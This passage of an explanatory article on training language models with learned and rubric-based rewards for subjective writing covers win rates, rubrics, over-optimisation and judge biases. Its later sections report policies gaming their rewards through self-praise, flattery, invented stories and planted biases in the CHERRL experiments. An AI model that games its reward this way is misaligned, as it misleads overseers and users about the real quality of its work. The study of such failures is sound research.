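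3. **Collecting examples.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 1,000 of the pairs twice, with the texts in both orders. The team kept the 500 pairs on which Claude had matched the human choice both times, then fine-tuned their own model on the resulting 1,000 critiques.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes several critiques of each pair. A critique earns 1 if its scores put the chosen text ahead and −1 if they put it behind. A correct lead of less than two points earns proportionally less, so a lead of one point earns 0.5. Another adjustment discourages the model from favouring either position.

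The last step creates a verifiable reward by treating the recorded human choice as the correct answer. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a critique can praise a text for the wrong reasons and still receive full reward. The first step removes the pairs that the scalar model scored as close, so the generative model trains on clearer cases and inherits some of the scalar model's preferences. The team also had to stop training early because their procedure skips any pair that the generative model always gets right or always gets wrong, and eventually it was skipping more than 95% of them.

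*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure for stories but made more use of the difficult pairs. Professional screenwriters had compared more than 4,000 pairs of stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched their choices on only about 1,400 pairs regardless of which story came first, and those pairs supplied the examples for fine-tuning. The remaining pairs were used for reinforcement learning, which needs only the human choice, not a correct critique to imitate. This stage gave extra weight to confident mistakes and hesitant correct verdicts, and less to confident correct ones.

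Li and colleagues also added pairs on which several language models agreed unanimously, whichever item was shown first. These are cheaper than screenwriters' judgements, but they train the reward model on preferences that other language models already share. The final model matched human judges 68% of the time.

### How scores become training signals

Group-relative training turns each answer's reward $R_i$ into an *advantage* relative to its group:

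$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If four letters score 6, 7, 7 and 8, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

If four letters instead score 7.00, 7.01, 7.01 and 7.02, the mean is 7.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.0071, so the advantages are again −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The policy receives as strong a signal as it did when the letters differed by two points, even though a reward model is unlikely to be accurate to a hundredth of a point.

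Learned scores have no natural unit, and dividing by their spread keeps one prompt from dominating the others merely because its scores vary more. If the errors in the scores were random, they would largely cancel out over thousands of groups, but a consistent bias won't. If a reward model gives darker images an extra 0.01, then in every group of otherwise equal images, the division makes that small difference push the policy towards darker images as strongly as a large one would.

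Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for failures they saw when training FLUX.1-dev, an openly available image generator. With the reward model UnifiedReward, scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, another reward model, the colours became badly oversaturated and quality collapsed at around step 160. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered, so its earlier collapse fits the explanation, but a comparison of two reward models is weak evidence.

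### Win rates within the group

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with win rates. A reward model compares every pair of images in a group of $G$, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j).$$

Here $\mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$ is 1 if image $i$ wins against image $j$ and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then converts the win rates into advantages with the same formula as before.

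The team trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score how faithfully it followed 600 new ones. The original model scored 61.30, the best version trained on ordinary scores reached 63.62, and Pref-GRPO reached 69.46. Pref-GRPO also came first on three automatic measures of image quality not used in training. When the team reversed a random 10% of the comparisons during training, the main score fell only to 67.92.

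The results are more convincing than the explanation, because win rates can also exaggerate tiny differences. If comparisons rank four letters in a clear order, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their advantages range from 1.34 to −1.34, however similar the letters are.

A control experiment nevertheless suggests that win rates help in themselves. The team kept UnifiedReward's scores but used them only to decide the winner of each pair, which removed much of the drift towards dark images. One plausible reason is that win rates limit an outlier's advantage. When one image in a group of eight scores far above seven closely matched ones, raw scores can give it an advantage of up to 2.65, while win rates without ties give it 1.53, however large its lead.

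However, the control scored only 64.32 on the benchmark. Most of Pref-GRPO's improvement therefore came from its pairwise reward model, which reasons about both images before choosing one.

The control needed no additional judge calls, so developers who already have a scalar reward can adopt it easily. *GOPO* (2026) also replaces raw scores with ranks and reports that a judge preferred the resulting policies to ordinary group-relative ones throughout training.

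If a judge compares every pair of answers in a group, the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the group size. *ArenaRL* (2026) instead ranks the answers through a tournament and assigns evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for first place to 0 for last. *SERL* (2025) uses no outside judge. The policy compares its own answers and earns a second reward for consistent judgements.

### A random member of the group as the reference

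Jia and colleagues' algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), makes far fewer comparisons. It picks one of 16 answers at random as a temporary reference, and the generative reward model compares the other 15 with it. BRPO gives an answer an advantage of 1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise, without dividing by the spread.

The result for a single group depends heavily on which answer is drawn as the reference. If the second best of four letters is drawn, only the best gets 1, but if the worst is drawn, the other three all get 1, including the mediocre third. Better letters still win more often over many draws, so BRPO roughly estimates the win rate from one comparison per answer. To avoid uninformative references, it discards a prompt if at least 13 of the 16 answers receive the same verdict. The team considered using a good answer from an earlier round as the reference,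 but the policy would soon produce better answers than that one.

A 32-billion-parameter base model trained with BRPO scored 3.84 on 211 writing prompts, as marked by a separate reward model. The same base model scored 2.83 when trained on scalar scores and 1.23 before either training. The scalar version also added far more explanation of its own merits to its answers, averaging 417 units of length compared with 58 for the BRPO version.

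The order was reversed on WritingBench, a public benchmark, where the scalar version scored 8.87 and the BRPO version 8.29. But Jia and colleagues report that the scalar version's answers had degenerated into largely unreadable text, so this result is hard to trust.

The difference was smaller when training started from a model that had already learned from examples. In human comparisons on 166 prompts, the BRPO version beat its starting point on 47, lost on 13 and tied on 106. Against the scalar version, it won on 28, lost on 18 and tied on 120, a margin that could easily be due to chance. The experiment changed the reward model and the algorithm together, so it can't show which of them prevented the unreadable text.

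### Better than the others, but good?

Relative rewards rank outputs against each other without measuring whether any of them is good. If a policy writes sixteen bad letters, the best one still wins and earns as much as the best of sixteen excellent letters. The average win rate in a group without ties is always one half, so it can't show whether the policy is improving. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) acknowledges that its reward curve can't show when training has converged, because the competing answers change along with the policy.

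This matters less for learning than it might seem, because ordinary group-relative training already subtracts the group's mean. Letters that score 2, 3, 3 and 4 produce the same advantages as letters that score 6, 7, 7 and 8. A weak policy also improves by being trained toward the best of its attempts, even when all of them are bad.

But a developer still has to know when to stop training and whether the model is good enough to release. A judge not used in training can help with both decisions. Some faults, such as getting the dead man's name wrong, should disqualify a letter even if the other letters are worse, so they need a separate check. Relative and absolute rewards can be combined. When Wang and colleagues added a score for how well each image matched its prompt, their benchmark result rose from 69.46 to 70.02, although image quality fell slightly.

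### A fixed ladder of references

Another solution is to compare every answer with references that stay the same throughout training. *R2-Write* (2026) uses one high-quality reference and gives an answer a reward of 1 if it beats the reference, 0.5 if it ties and 0 if it loses. But once the policy beats that reference every time, all its answers get a reward of 1 and their advantages become zero.

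*Tournament Style RL*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares each answer with a small set of ranked references of varying quality. The reward is the share of references the answer beats, so a letter that beats three of five reference letters earns 0.6. A given reward means the same throughout training, so a rising average is evidence of progress, at least by the judge's standards. With five references, a single mistaken verdict changes the reward by only 0.2. Across four subjective tasks and two models, the method produced better results than existing approaches, and people who compared the outputs blind also preferred its outputs.

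References may also make the judge more accurate. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports that weaker judges improved substantially when they had reference answers from leading models, and that stronger judges could benefit from human-written ones. But somebody has to collect and rank the references in advance. If the reward is an answer's place in that ranking, an answer that already beats the top reference can't earn more by improving, and two answers that fall between the same references earn the same reward.

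The methods also differ in cost. For 16 answers to one prompt, with one call per comparison, they need:

| Source of the reward | Judge or reward-model calls |
|---|---|
| A separate score for each answer | 16 |
| Win rates within the group | 120 |
| One random member as the reference | 15 |
| A ladder of five references | 80 |

Judging each pair in both orders would double the last three figures. The calls can run in parallel, so the delay grows more slowly than the number of calls. In Wang and colleagues' timing test, moving from scores to win rates raised the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images per group, and from 5 to 22 seconds with sixteen.

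### Turning the comparison into a multiple-choice question

Zhang and colleagues avoided most of these calls by having the policy do the comparing. They turned about 20,000 recorded preferences into multiple-choice questions, with the two answers in random order, and rewarded the policy for picking the preferred one. They dropped questions that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time. If 12 of 16 attempts at a question are right, each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73.

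This is almost the same as the last step in training a generative reward model, except that the developer then uses the trained model to write. The reward is exact, but the model can earn it half the time by guessing.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the questions themselves. The team also mixed in a learned reward, with a weight of only 0.1, on a small set of ordinary prompts. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 35.60 across the seven benchmarks when those prompts came from the preference data and 40.76 when they came from a more varied collection. That 5.16-point difference is larger than the method's 3.29-point lead over ordinary training with a learned reward.

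Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the preference data alone explained the gain. They used the same pairs for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, without generating new answers. This version averaged 33.77, barely above the untrained model's 32.66. Because it had no learned reward mixed in, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the multiple-choice format.

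The benefit also varied between models. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 2.3 points based on the averages in the paper's results, although the paper's text gives 2.6. A 14-billion-parameter model without built-in reasoning gained only 0.5 points. The team takes this as a sign that the method depends on strong reasoning ability.

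## Rewarding against written criteria

A comparison records which of two letters somebody chose, but not why. A rubric states the reasons in advance, and the reward is the weighted share of its criteria that the answer meets, according to the judge:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $c_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ is true of the answer and 0 if it isn't. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. The denominator is the sum of only the positive weights, so an answer with every desired quality and no faults earns 1.

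In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid negative weights in their experiments by rewording criteria about faults as positive ones, such as "The response avoids misinformation". For any one prompt, this ranks the answers in the same order as negative weights would, and it gives the same advantages once group-relative training divides by the spread of the rewards. They also point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer matches the known solution.

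### A rubric for a short speech

Suppose Anna asks for a short speech to give at her father's funeral, and the policy writes three.

| Criterion | Weight | Speech A | Speech B | Speech C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has at most 250 words | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tells a specific story about Tomas | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is vivid and concise | 3 | Vivid but wordy | Yes | Yes |
| Contains a cliché about death | −2 | No | No | Yes |
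| **Reward from a lenient judge** | | **1.0** | **1.0** | **0.3** |

The third criterion combines two qualities but allows only a yes or a no. A lenient judge would accept speech A because it is vivid, so it would tie with speech B and training would not favor the better speech. A strict judge would give speech A 0.7, the same score as a speech that was both flat and wordy. Splitting the criterion into "vivid" and "concise", worth 1.5 points each, gives speech A 0.85. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) can award half credit, which would also produce 0.85, but the score alone wouldn't show which quality was missing.

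Adding up points can also give very different answers the same score. A speech that tells a story about Tomas but is long and flat earns 0.5, and so does a short, vivid speech that never mentions anything he did. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the criteria more like exam questions. The method estimates how hard each criterion is to meet and how well it separates good answers from bad ones, then infers an answer's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. It assumes that a better answer is always more likely to meet each criterion, which is doubtful for some matters of style.

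### Who writes the criteria

A domain rubric applies the same criteria to every prompt of one kind. A small team can write it once, so it costs little, but it can't cover details specific to a single prompt, such as Tomas.

Using a separate rubric for each prompt means writing thousands of rubrics. Doctors wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a test made up of 5,000 medical conversations. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, instead had language models write about 300,000 criteria for some 41,000 medical and scientific questions, using reference answers as a stand-in for expert guidance.

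In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, policies trained with these machine-written rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for rubrics written by people. That gap means little, because what appears to be the same machine-written setup scored 37.2% elsewhere in the paper. Without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. So a language model can more easily replace people in writing the criteria than in knowing what a good answer looks like.

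Developers can also revise a rubric during training when they notice high-scoring answers that aren't good. This takes continuing attention from people or a strong model. It also makes progress harder to track, because a score of 0.8 under the new criteria doesn't mean the same as 0.8 under the old ones.

### A separate rubric for every question

*Rubrics as Rewards*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses per-prompt rubrics throughout. Training takes four steps:

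1. A language model reads a question and its reference answer, writes 7 to 20 criteria, and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For a question about a patient with severe acidosis, the criteria include the right formula, a safe dose for the first four hours, and the reason for correcting the problem only partly at first.
2. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, writes 16 answers.
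3. GPT-4o-mini judges them. In the explicit version, it marks each criterion separately and a program adds up the weights. In the implicit version, it reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10.
4. Group-relative training uses the scores as rewards.

The implicit version did best overall. On HealthBench, it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on the judge's scores without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases as a judge. The implicit version also scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, where the judge's biases hardly matter.

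The smaller experiment helps separate the effects of the rubric and the reference answers. Training on a bare score resulted in 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written without one raised it to 32.0%. A rubric based on reference answers reached 35.9%. The rubric and the reference help about equally, and they help more together. But medicine and science have many facts to write criteria about, so these results may not carry over to prose or tact.

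### Vetoes and training in stages

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) applied rubrics to style and empathy in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They collected more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models or both. They used these and just over 5,000 training prompts to train Rubicon from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. Each criterion has a description, a weight and several score levels. A rubric for plain narrative, for example, rewards short sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion.

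The team first dropped prompts on which the untrained model already scored very high or very low. It then trained the model in two stages, first on instruction-following, with program checks and fixed rubrics, and then on creative and emotional tasks, with criteria for individual prompts. The team separated the stages because each kind of training harmed the other skill. A model trained only on creativity and empathy lost about 6 points on each of two instruction-following tests, while one trained only on instructions lost 2.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence.

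Rubicon's reward also goes beyond a weighted sum. If an answer fails a critical criterion, a "veto" cancels its whole reward. Once an answer does well enough on one criterion, further improvement there counts for less, so the policy has to improve on others. Another adjustment widens the differences between high-scoring answers, which would otherwise earn almost the same reward. After the policy learned to exploit particular criteria in early training runs, the team added a veto that gives zero reward to answers that open by praising the question or that contain self-praise.

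Across seven benchmarks, the average rose from 65.29 to 70.50. More than a third of that gain came from a 13-point rise on Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades writing. The two benchmarks that test writing itself rose by 4.07 and 4.46 points.

The sample that Huang and colleagues print to show the plain style is less encouraging. Asked when it has felt most alive, Rubicon describes a trek through the Alps with "a symphony of ache" and snowflakes that "danced like tiny stars", which is close to the opposite of what the rubric asks for. It also invents an experience, whereas the untrained model said it has no experiences. One sample is weak evidence about a model, but the team chose this one to illustrate that style.

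### A model that judges its own answers

Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, combines rubrics with comparisons and acts as its own judge. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Before reinforcement learning, K2 trains on human and other preference data until it is a competent critic.
2. K2 writes several answers to a prompt.
3. K2 then compares the answers in pairs against three sets of criteria. The *core* criteria cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. The *prescriptive* criteria forbid opening compliments and sentences that explain why the answer is good. The company's data team writes further criteria for particular kinds of request.
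4. Throughout training, K2 also practises judging answers to tasks with verifiable rewards, which keeps its standards up to date as its answers improve.

There are no fixed weights. K2 can balance the criteria against its own preferences, even though the developers can mark some criteria as mandatory.

According to the report, practice on checkable tasks also improves K2's judgement on subjective ones. That is plausible for skills used in both kinds of task, such as noticing a contradiction or an ignored instruction. It is less clear why practice at recognising correct proofs would help K2 recognise a moving speech.

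The finished K2 model had a win rate of 85.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by a language model. In July 2025, it ranked fifth overall and first among open models in a public vote by users. But those results reflect everything that went into K2, so we can't tell from them how much the self-critique reward contributed.

### Criteria that run as code

A program can check some criteria exactly, such as the word limit for Anna's speech. Rubicon and K2's training both use Python checks for constraints like this. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) calls a criterion mechanical if a program can work out the verdict from the text alone, and semantic if the verdict needs judgement. Its judge writes and runs short programs for the mechanical criteria and reasons about the rest.

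The same paper separates hard rules from general principles. An answer's total is the sum of its scores on the hard rules, plus 1/101 of its average score on the principles. The 101 suggests that principles are scored out of 100. If so, the principles add less than one point in total, and an answer that breaks one more hard rule than another can't make up for it by scoring higher on the principles.

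Judge Code-guided RL tries to turn the semantic criteria into code as well. A coding model translates each rubric into Python before training, so no judge has to read the answers. *Compiling the Subjective* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that the method scored 70.05 on creative-writing benchmarks, compared with 72.72 for a generative reward model, and trained more than twice as fast. Its developers also proved that checking one of nine criteria, chosen at random, gives the right training signal on average. If the criteria count equally, the expected result of one check is the share of criteria that the answer meets, though each individual reward is much noisier.

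Chauhan doubts that code can capture qualities such as empathy or emotional resonance, because programs mostly match words, count them or check structure. A program could count the emotional words in Anna's speech, but a restrained speech might contain none and still make people cry.

### Adding criteria one at a time

When a judge applies a whole rubric at once, the policy gets a single number that doesn't show which criterion raised it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 training steps. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of stories for a prompt on each active criterion, and a story's reward is its weighted win rate. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half. This prevents the policy from spending too long on any one criterion. But with eight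 stories and 13 active criteria, each prompt needs 364 comparisons.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short fiction. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's over the original's 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 is the judge, the ablations show what each part of the method contributed:

| Training method | Win rate against the original model |
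|---|---|
| Whole rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% |
| Criteria added gradually, absolute scores | 55.7% |
| Whole rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% |

Most of the benefit came from comparisons for stories, but from adding the criteria gradually on HealthBench. Ordinary rubric training improved the HealthBench score by 8.26%, adding criteria gradually but still using absolute scores improved it by 13.40%, and the full method improved it by 14.60%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can give reliable absolute scores for medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but not for whether a story has a clear plot.

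The full method also slightly outperformed rubrics written for each prompt, which improved the score by 13.52%. This seems to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that general criteria do worse. But Motwani and colleagues derived their 13 general criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so their list was unusually well suited to the test.

### Do the parts add up?

The case for breaking quality into criteria rests on the premises that quality has parts, that the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and that judgments of the parts add up to a judgment of the whole. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues add in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that criteria have a practical advantage, because they let an answer earn partial credit for what it gets right.

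Quality may have too many parts to list, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, also argue that the best way to combine them depends on the prompt. They train a critic to name the one thing most likely to be wrong with an answer, and an outside check decides whether the critic is right. On eight-sentence biographies, this produced a factual precision of 0.889, compared with 0.867 for a method that checked every fact, and it needed less than a fifth as many checks. A critic could also pick out the weakest sentence in Anna's speech, but we couldn't use an encyclopaedia to check whether that sentence is weak.

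There is good evidence that criteria help machine judges. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, judges of every size were better at recognising the doctor-approved answer when given a rubric, and small judges gained most. However, the rejected answers were deliberately altered versions of the approved ones, and a rubric may be especially useful for spotting a missing item. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that rubrics also made judges agree more with people, and with each other, on 671 web-development tasks.

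Naming a part doesn't always make it easy to judge. Zhu and colleagues found that professional designers agreed about colour harmony little more than they would by chance, even when they assessed it by itself. Similarly, two readers may disagree as much about whether a speech is vivid as about whether it is good. Criteria help most when they turn a vague question into a nearly factual one.

The weakest premise is that a piece's quality is the sum of its scores on each criterion. Anna's speech could have 240 words, a true story about Tomas mending a neighbour's bicycle, sharp details and no clichés, and still be dull. She could also break a rule deliberately and improve the speech. If Tomas answered every misfortune with "life goes on", Anna might end with those words because everyone in the room will remember him saying them. She would lose two points for using a cliché, even though it is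 the best line in the speech.

Experiments support this. Motwani and colleagues trained models on single criteria, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, but the stories' overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Training on every criterion at once is more balanced, but it doesn't guarantee better overall quality. With Claude 4.5 Opus as the judge, the model trained with the full method scored slightly lower on the rubric than the original model (40.0 compared with 40.8), yet it won 59.2% of direct comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues also got better results from a judge that read the whole rubric and gave an overall score than from adding up separate verdicts on each criterion.

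One reply is to use criteria to screen out faults and comparisons to rank what remains. A speech that gets Tomas's name wrong would get no reward, and each remaining speech would get a reward equal to its win rate against the others. The dull speech would pass the screen but lose to better ones. K2's training comes close to this because it combines comparisons with a few prohibitions, and Rubicon uses vetoes for the screening step.

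This answers the objection only if the screen is narrow. A ban on clichés would eliminate Anna's ending before anybody could compare it, so the screen should check only for faults that no good speech would have. The judge should also decide which speech is better overall, which requires taste that the rubric can't replace.

### A record that people can amend

A scalar reward model might give speech C a score of 0.3 with no explanation. The rubric shows that speech C lost five points for having no story and two for a cliché. If Anna's family thinks the cliché belongs there, the developer can delete the rubric's penalty for it and score the speech again. Changing how a scalar model scores speeches usually requires collecting new comparisons and retraining it.

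*Autorubric* (2026), a framework for this kind of judging, records a score and an explanation for each criterion. In a small test that used its scores as rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter model, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The same 81 prompts were also used to select the best version of the model, so the true gain may be smaller.

The record can also guide what to train next. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups criteria by the capability they test, finds which capabilities a model is weak in, and gives those extra attention in training. This raised scores on science questions by up to 7.43 points.

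The explanations still come from a language model and may not be the real cause of its verdicts, so people also need to check the verdicts. *Trace2Eval* (2026) gave a judge an expert-written rubric for computer programs, but the judge's scores didn't match human scores closely enough. It then reworded the scoring instructions over several rounds, keeping the criteria and weights unchanged. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, rubrics revised by people were generally stricter than those written by language models, because people had tightened vague or permissive criteria.

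Written criteria also make it easier to trace a side effect to its source. The K2 report warns that the model may sound more certain than it should, and says the likely causes are a rule against disclaimers and hedging and a preference for clear, single answers. A developer who wanted a more cautious model could start by rewriting those two criteria.

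## How training exploits an imperfect reward

The overconfidence that the K2 report warns about is part of a wider problem. A policy learns whatever raises its reward, including habits that nobody meant to encourage. If a judge scores long answers higher, for instance, the policy can raise its reward more easily by writing more than by writing better. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy exploits a flaw in the reward instead of improving its work.

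### Noise, bias and omission

A judge's score for an output has three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

Noise is error without a pattern, such as when a judge gives a draft of Anna's funeral speech a 7, then an 8 on a second reading. If the judge gives every long speech an extra point, the error has a pattern and is called bias.

A reward can also leave out something that matters. The rubric for Anna's speech gives five points for a specific story about Tomas, whether or not it is true, so a policy with no information about Tomas can earn all five by inventing one. In the equation, this omission counts as bias because truth adds to the quality of the speech but not to its score. A more careful judge might stop favouring long speeches, but it would still give an invented story five points under this rubric, so the omission needs a different remedy.

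The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes such gaps to compressing many human values into one number.

### Choosing the best of sixteen speeches

Noise does the least harm. Suppose the policy writes 16 speeches and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Speech quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds independent normal noise of the same size, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The largest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning speech scores about 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5 points above average.

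Only part of that lead is real. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), three OpenAI researchers give the share of a score's lead that reflects true quality:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

Here the share is one half, so the winning speech is about 1.25 points better than average.

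A perfect judge would have picked a speech 1.77 points better than average, so the noise loses about 30% of the possible improvement. The developer can make up the loss by generating 100 speeches instead of 16, because the noisy judge's pick would then also be about 1.77 points better than average. Averaging four independent verdicts on each of the 16 speeches would raise the improvement to about 1.58 points.

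With noise like this, a higher score always means higher expected quality. If the judge occasionally made enormous errors, the top-scoring speeches would mostly be lucky ones, and the improvement would shrink towards zero. Even then, noise alone would not make the expected quality of a chosen speech worse than average.

### Why a learnable bias is worse

Now suppose the judge adds 0.3 points for every flowery phrase, while each phrase makes the speech 0.1 points worse, so each one raises the score by a net 0.2. Ten phrases raise the score by 2 points and lower the quality by 1, and twenty double both figures. As long as the judge keeps adding points, training rewards the policy for adding more phrases.

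If the developer only picks from 16 finished speeches, the worst possible result is the most flowery of the 16. Training removes that limit because each update makes flowery phrases more common, so the next 16 speeches are more flowery to begin with. Noise in the scores doesn't build up in the same way, because a speech that scored well by luck has no feature that would make later speeches score well too.

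Some errors look random to a person but are still learnable. A reward model that always gives extra points for some rare word is biased, even if nobody can explain why. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists repeated rare tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) among the signs that a policy is gaming its reward. Another sign is wordy, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

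A quality that the reward omits may survive training if keeping it doesn't lower the policy's score. Spelling, for example, can stay correct without being rewarded. But an omitted quality tends to decline when it competes with a rewarded one. Training on a rubric that gives points for each topic covered and none for brevity will produce longer and longer speeches.

### The over-optimisation curve

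Gao and colleagues were the first to measure systematically what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a learned reward. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels and then optimised a policy against the proxies. The policy's scores from the gold model rose, peaked and then fell, while its scores from the proxies kept rising.

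When the policy picks the best of $n$ answers, the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The constant $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly exploitation eats into the improvement. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, the policy is no better than when it started. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

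For reinforcement learning, the best fit was $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which also rises and then falls. The decline is evidence against a purely noisy reward, because well-behaved noise can waste effort but can't lower quality. Larger proxy reward models and more data led to higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy.

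Those experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, but later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

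Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy can safely move if its reward model learned from $M$ comparisons. With $K$ as the permitted KL divergence, they find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

So the limit $K$ should grow in proportion to $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. A smaller limit wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles $\log M$ but raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in tests that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges.

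This is encouraging for subjective tasks, where good comparisons are expensive. If the formula holds for stories, the roughly 4,000 comparisons that Li and colleagues collected from screenwriters would support about 85% of the improvement that 100,000 could. But Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so there may be a minimum number of comparisons needed.

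### The known biases of machine judges

Researchers have documented several biases in language models that act as judges, and developers have a usual control for each:

| Bias | What the judge favours | Usual control |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The text in a particular place, often the first | Judge each pair in both orders and average |
| Length | Longer answers | Correct the score for length |
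| Self-preference | Text by the same model or a related one | Use judges from several model families |
| Self-praise | Answers that say how good they are | Cancel the reward for such answers |
| Tone | Polite, warm or flattering answers | Forbid opening compliments and similar phrases |

A policy can't control where its answer appears, so randomizing the order of the answers turns position bias into noise. The other four biases are more dangerous because they reward things the policy controls.

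The controls also have gaps. Judge models from different families can share a bias, such as a preference for machine-written prose. A ban on opening compliments doesn't cover flattery later in the answer. Using human judges instead wouldn't solve this, since human approval also helped produce the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for flattering its users.

### Planting a bias on purpose

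In an ordinary training run, nobody knows the true quality of the outputs or all the judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CHERRL, a training environment with a known bias. It uses two judges, both copies of Qwen3.5-27B. One scores each answer against a rubric. The other checks only for a planted feature and adds 0.5 to the score if it finds it. The researchers can therefore see how much of the reward comes from the rubric and how much from the bonus.

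The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on the medical conversations in HealthBench. In each run, they planted one of four biases: a preference for certain words, a rigid format, a tone with blessing phrases, or self-praise. In the medical run on word choice, for example, answers earned the bonus for closing with phrases like "feel free".

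The team treated hacking as having begun at the first step where the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers containing the planted feature had both passed their thresholds. To avoid relying on one choice of thresholds, they tried twelve pairs and used the most common result.

| Task | Planted bias | Onset of hacking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | Tone | Step 68 | 1.02 |
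| Medical conversations | Words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical conversations | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Medical conversations | Format | None seen | – |
| Instruction-following | Words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction-following | Format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Instruction-following | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| Instruction-following | Tone | None seen | – |

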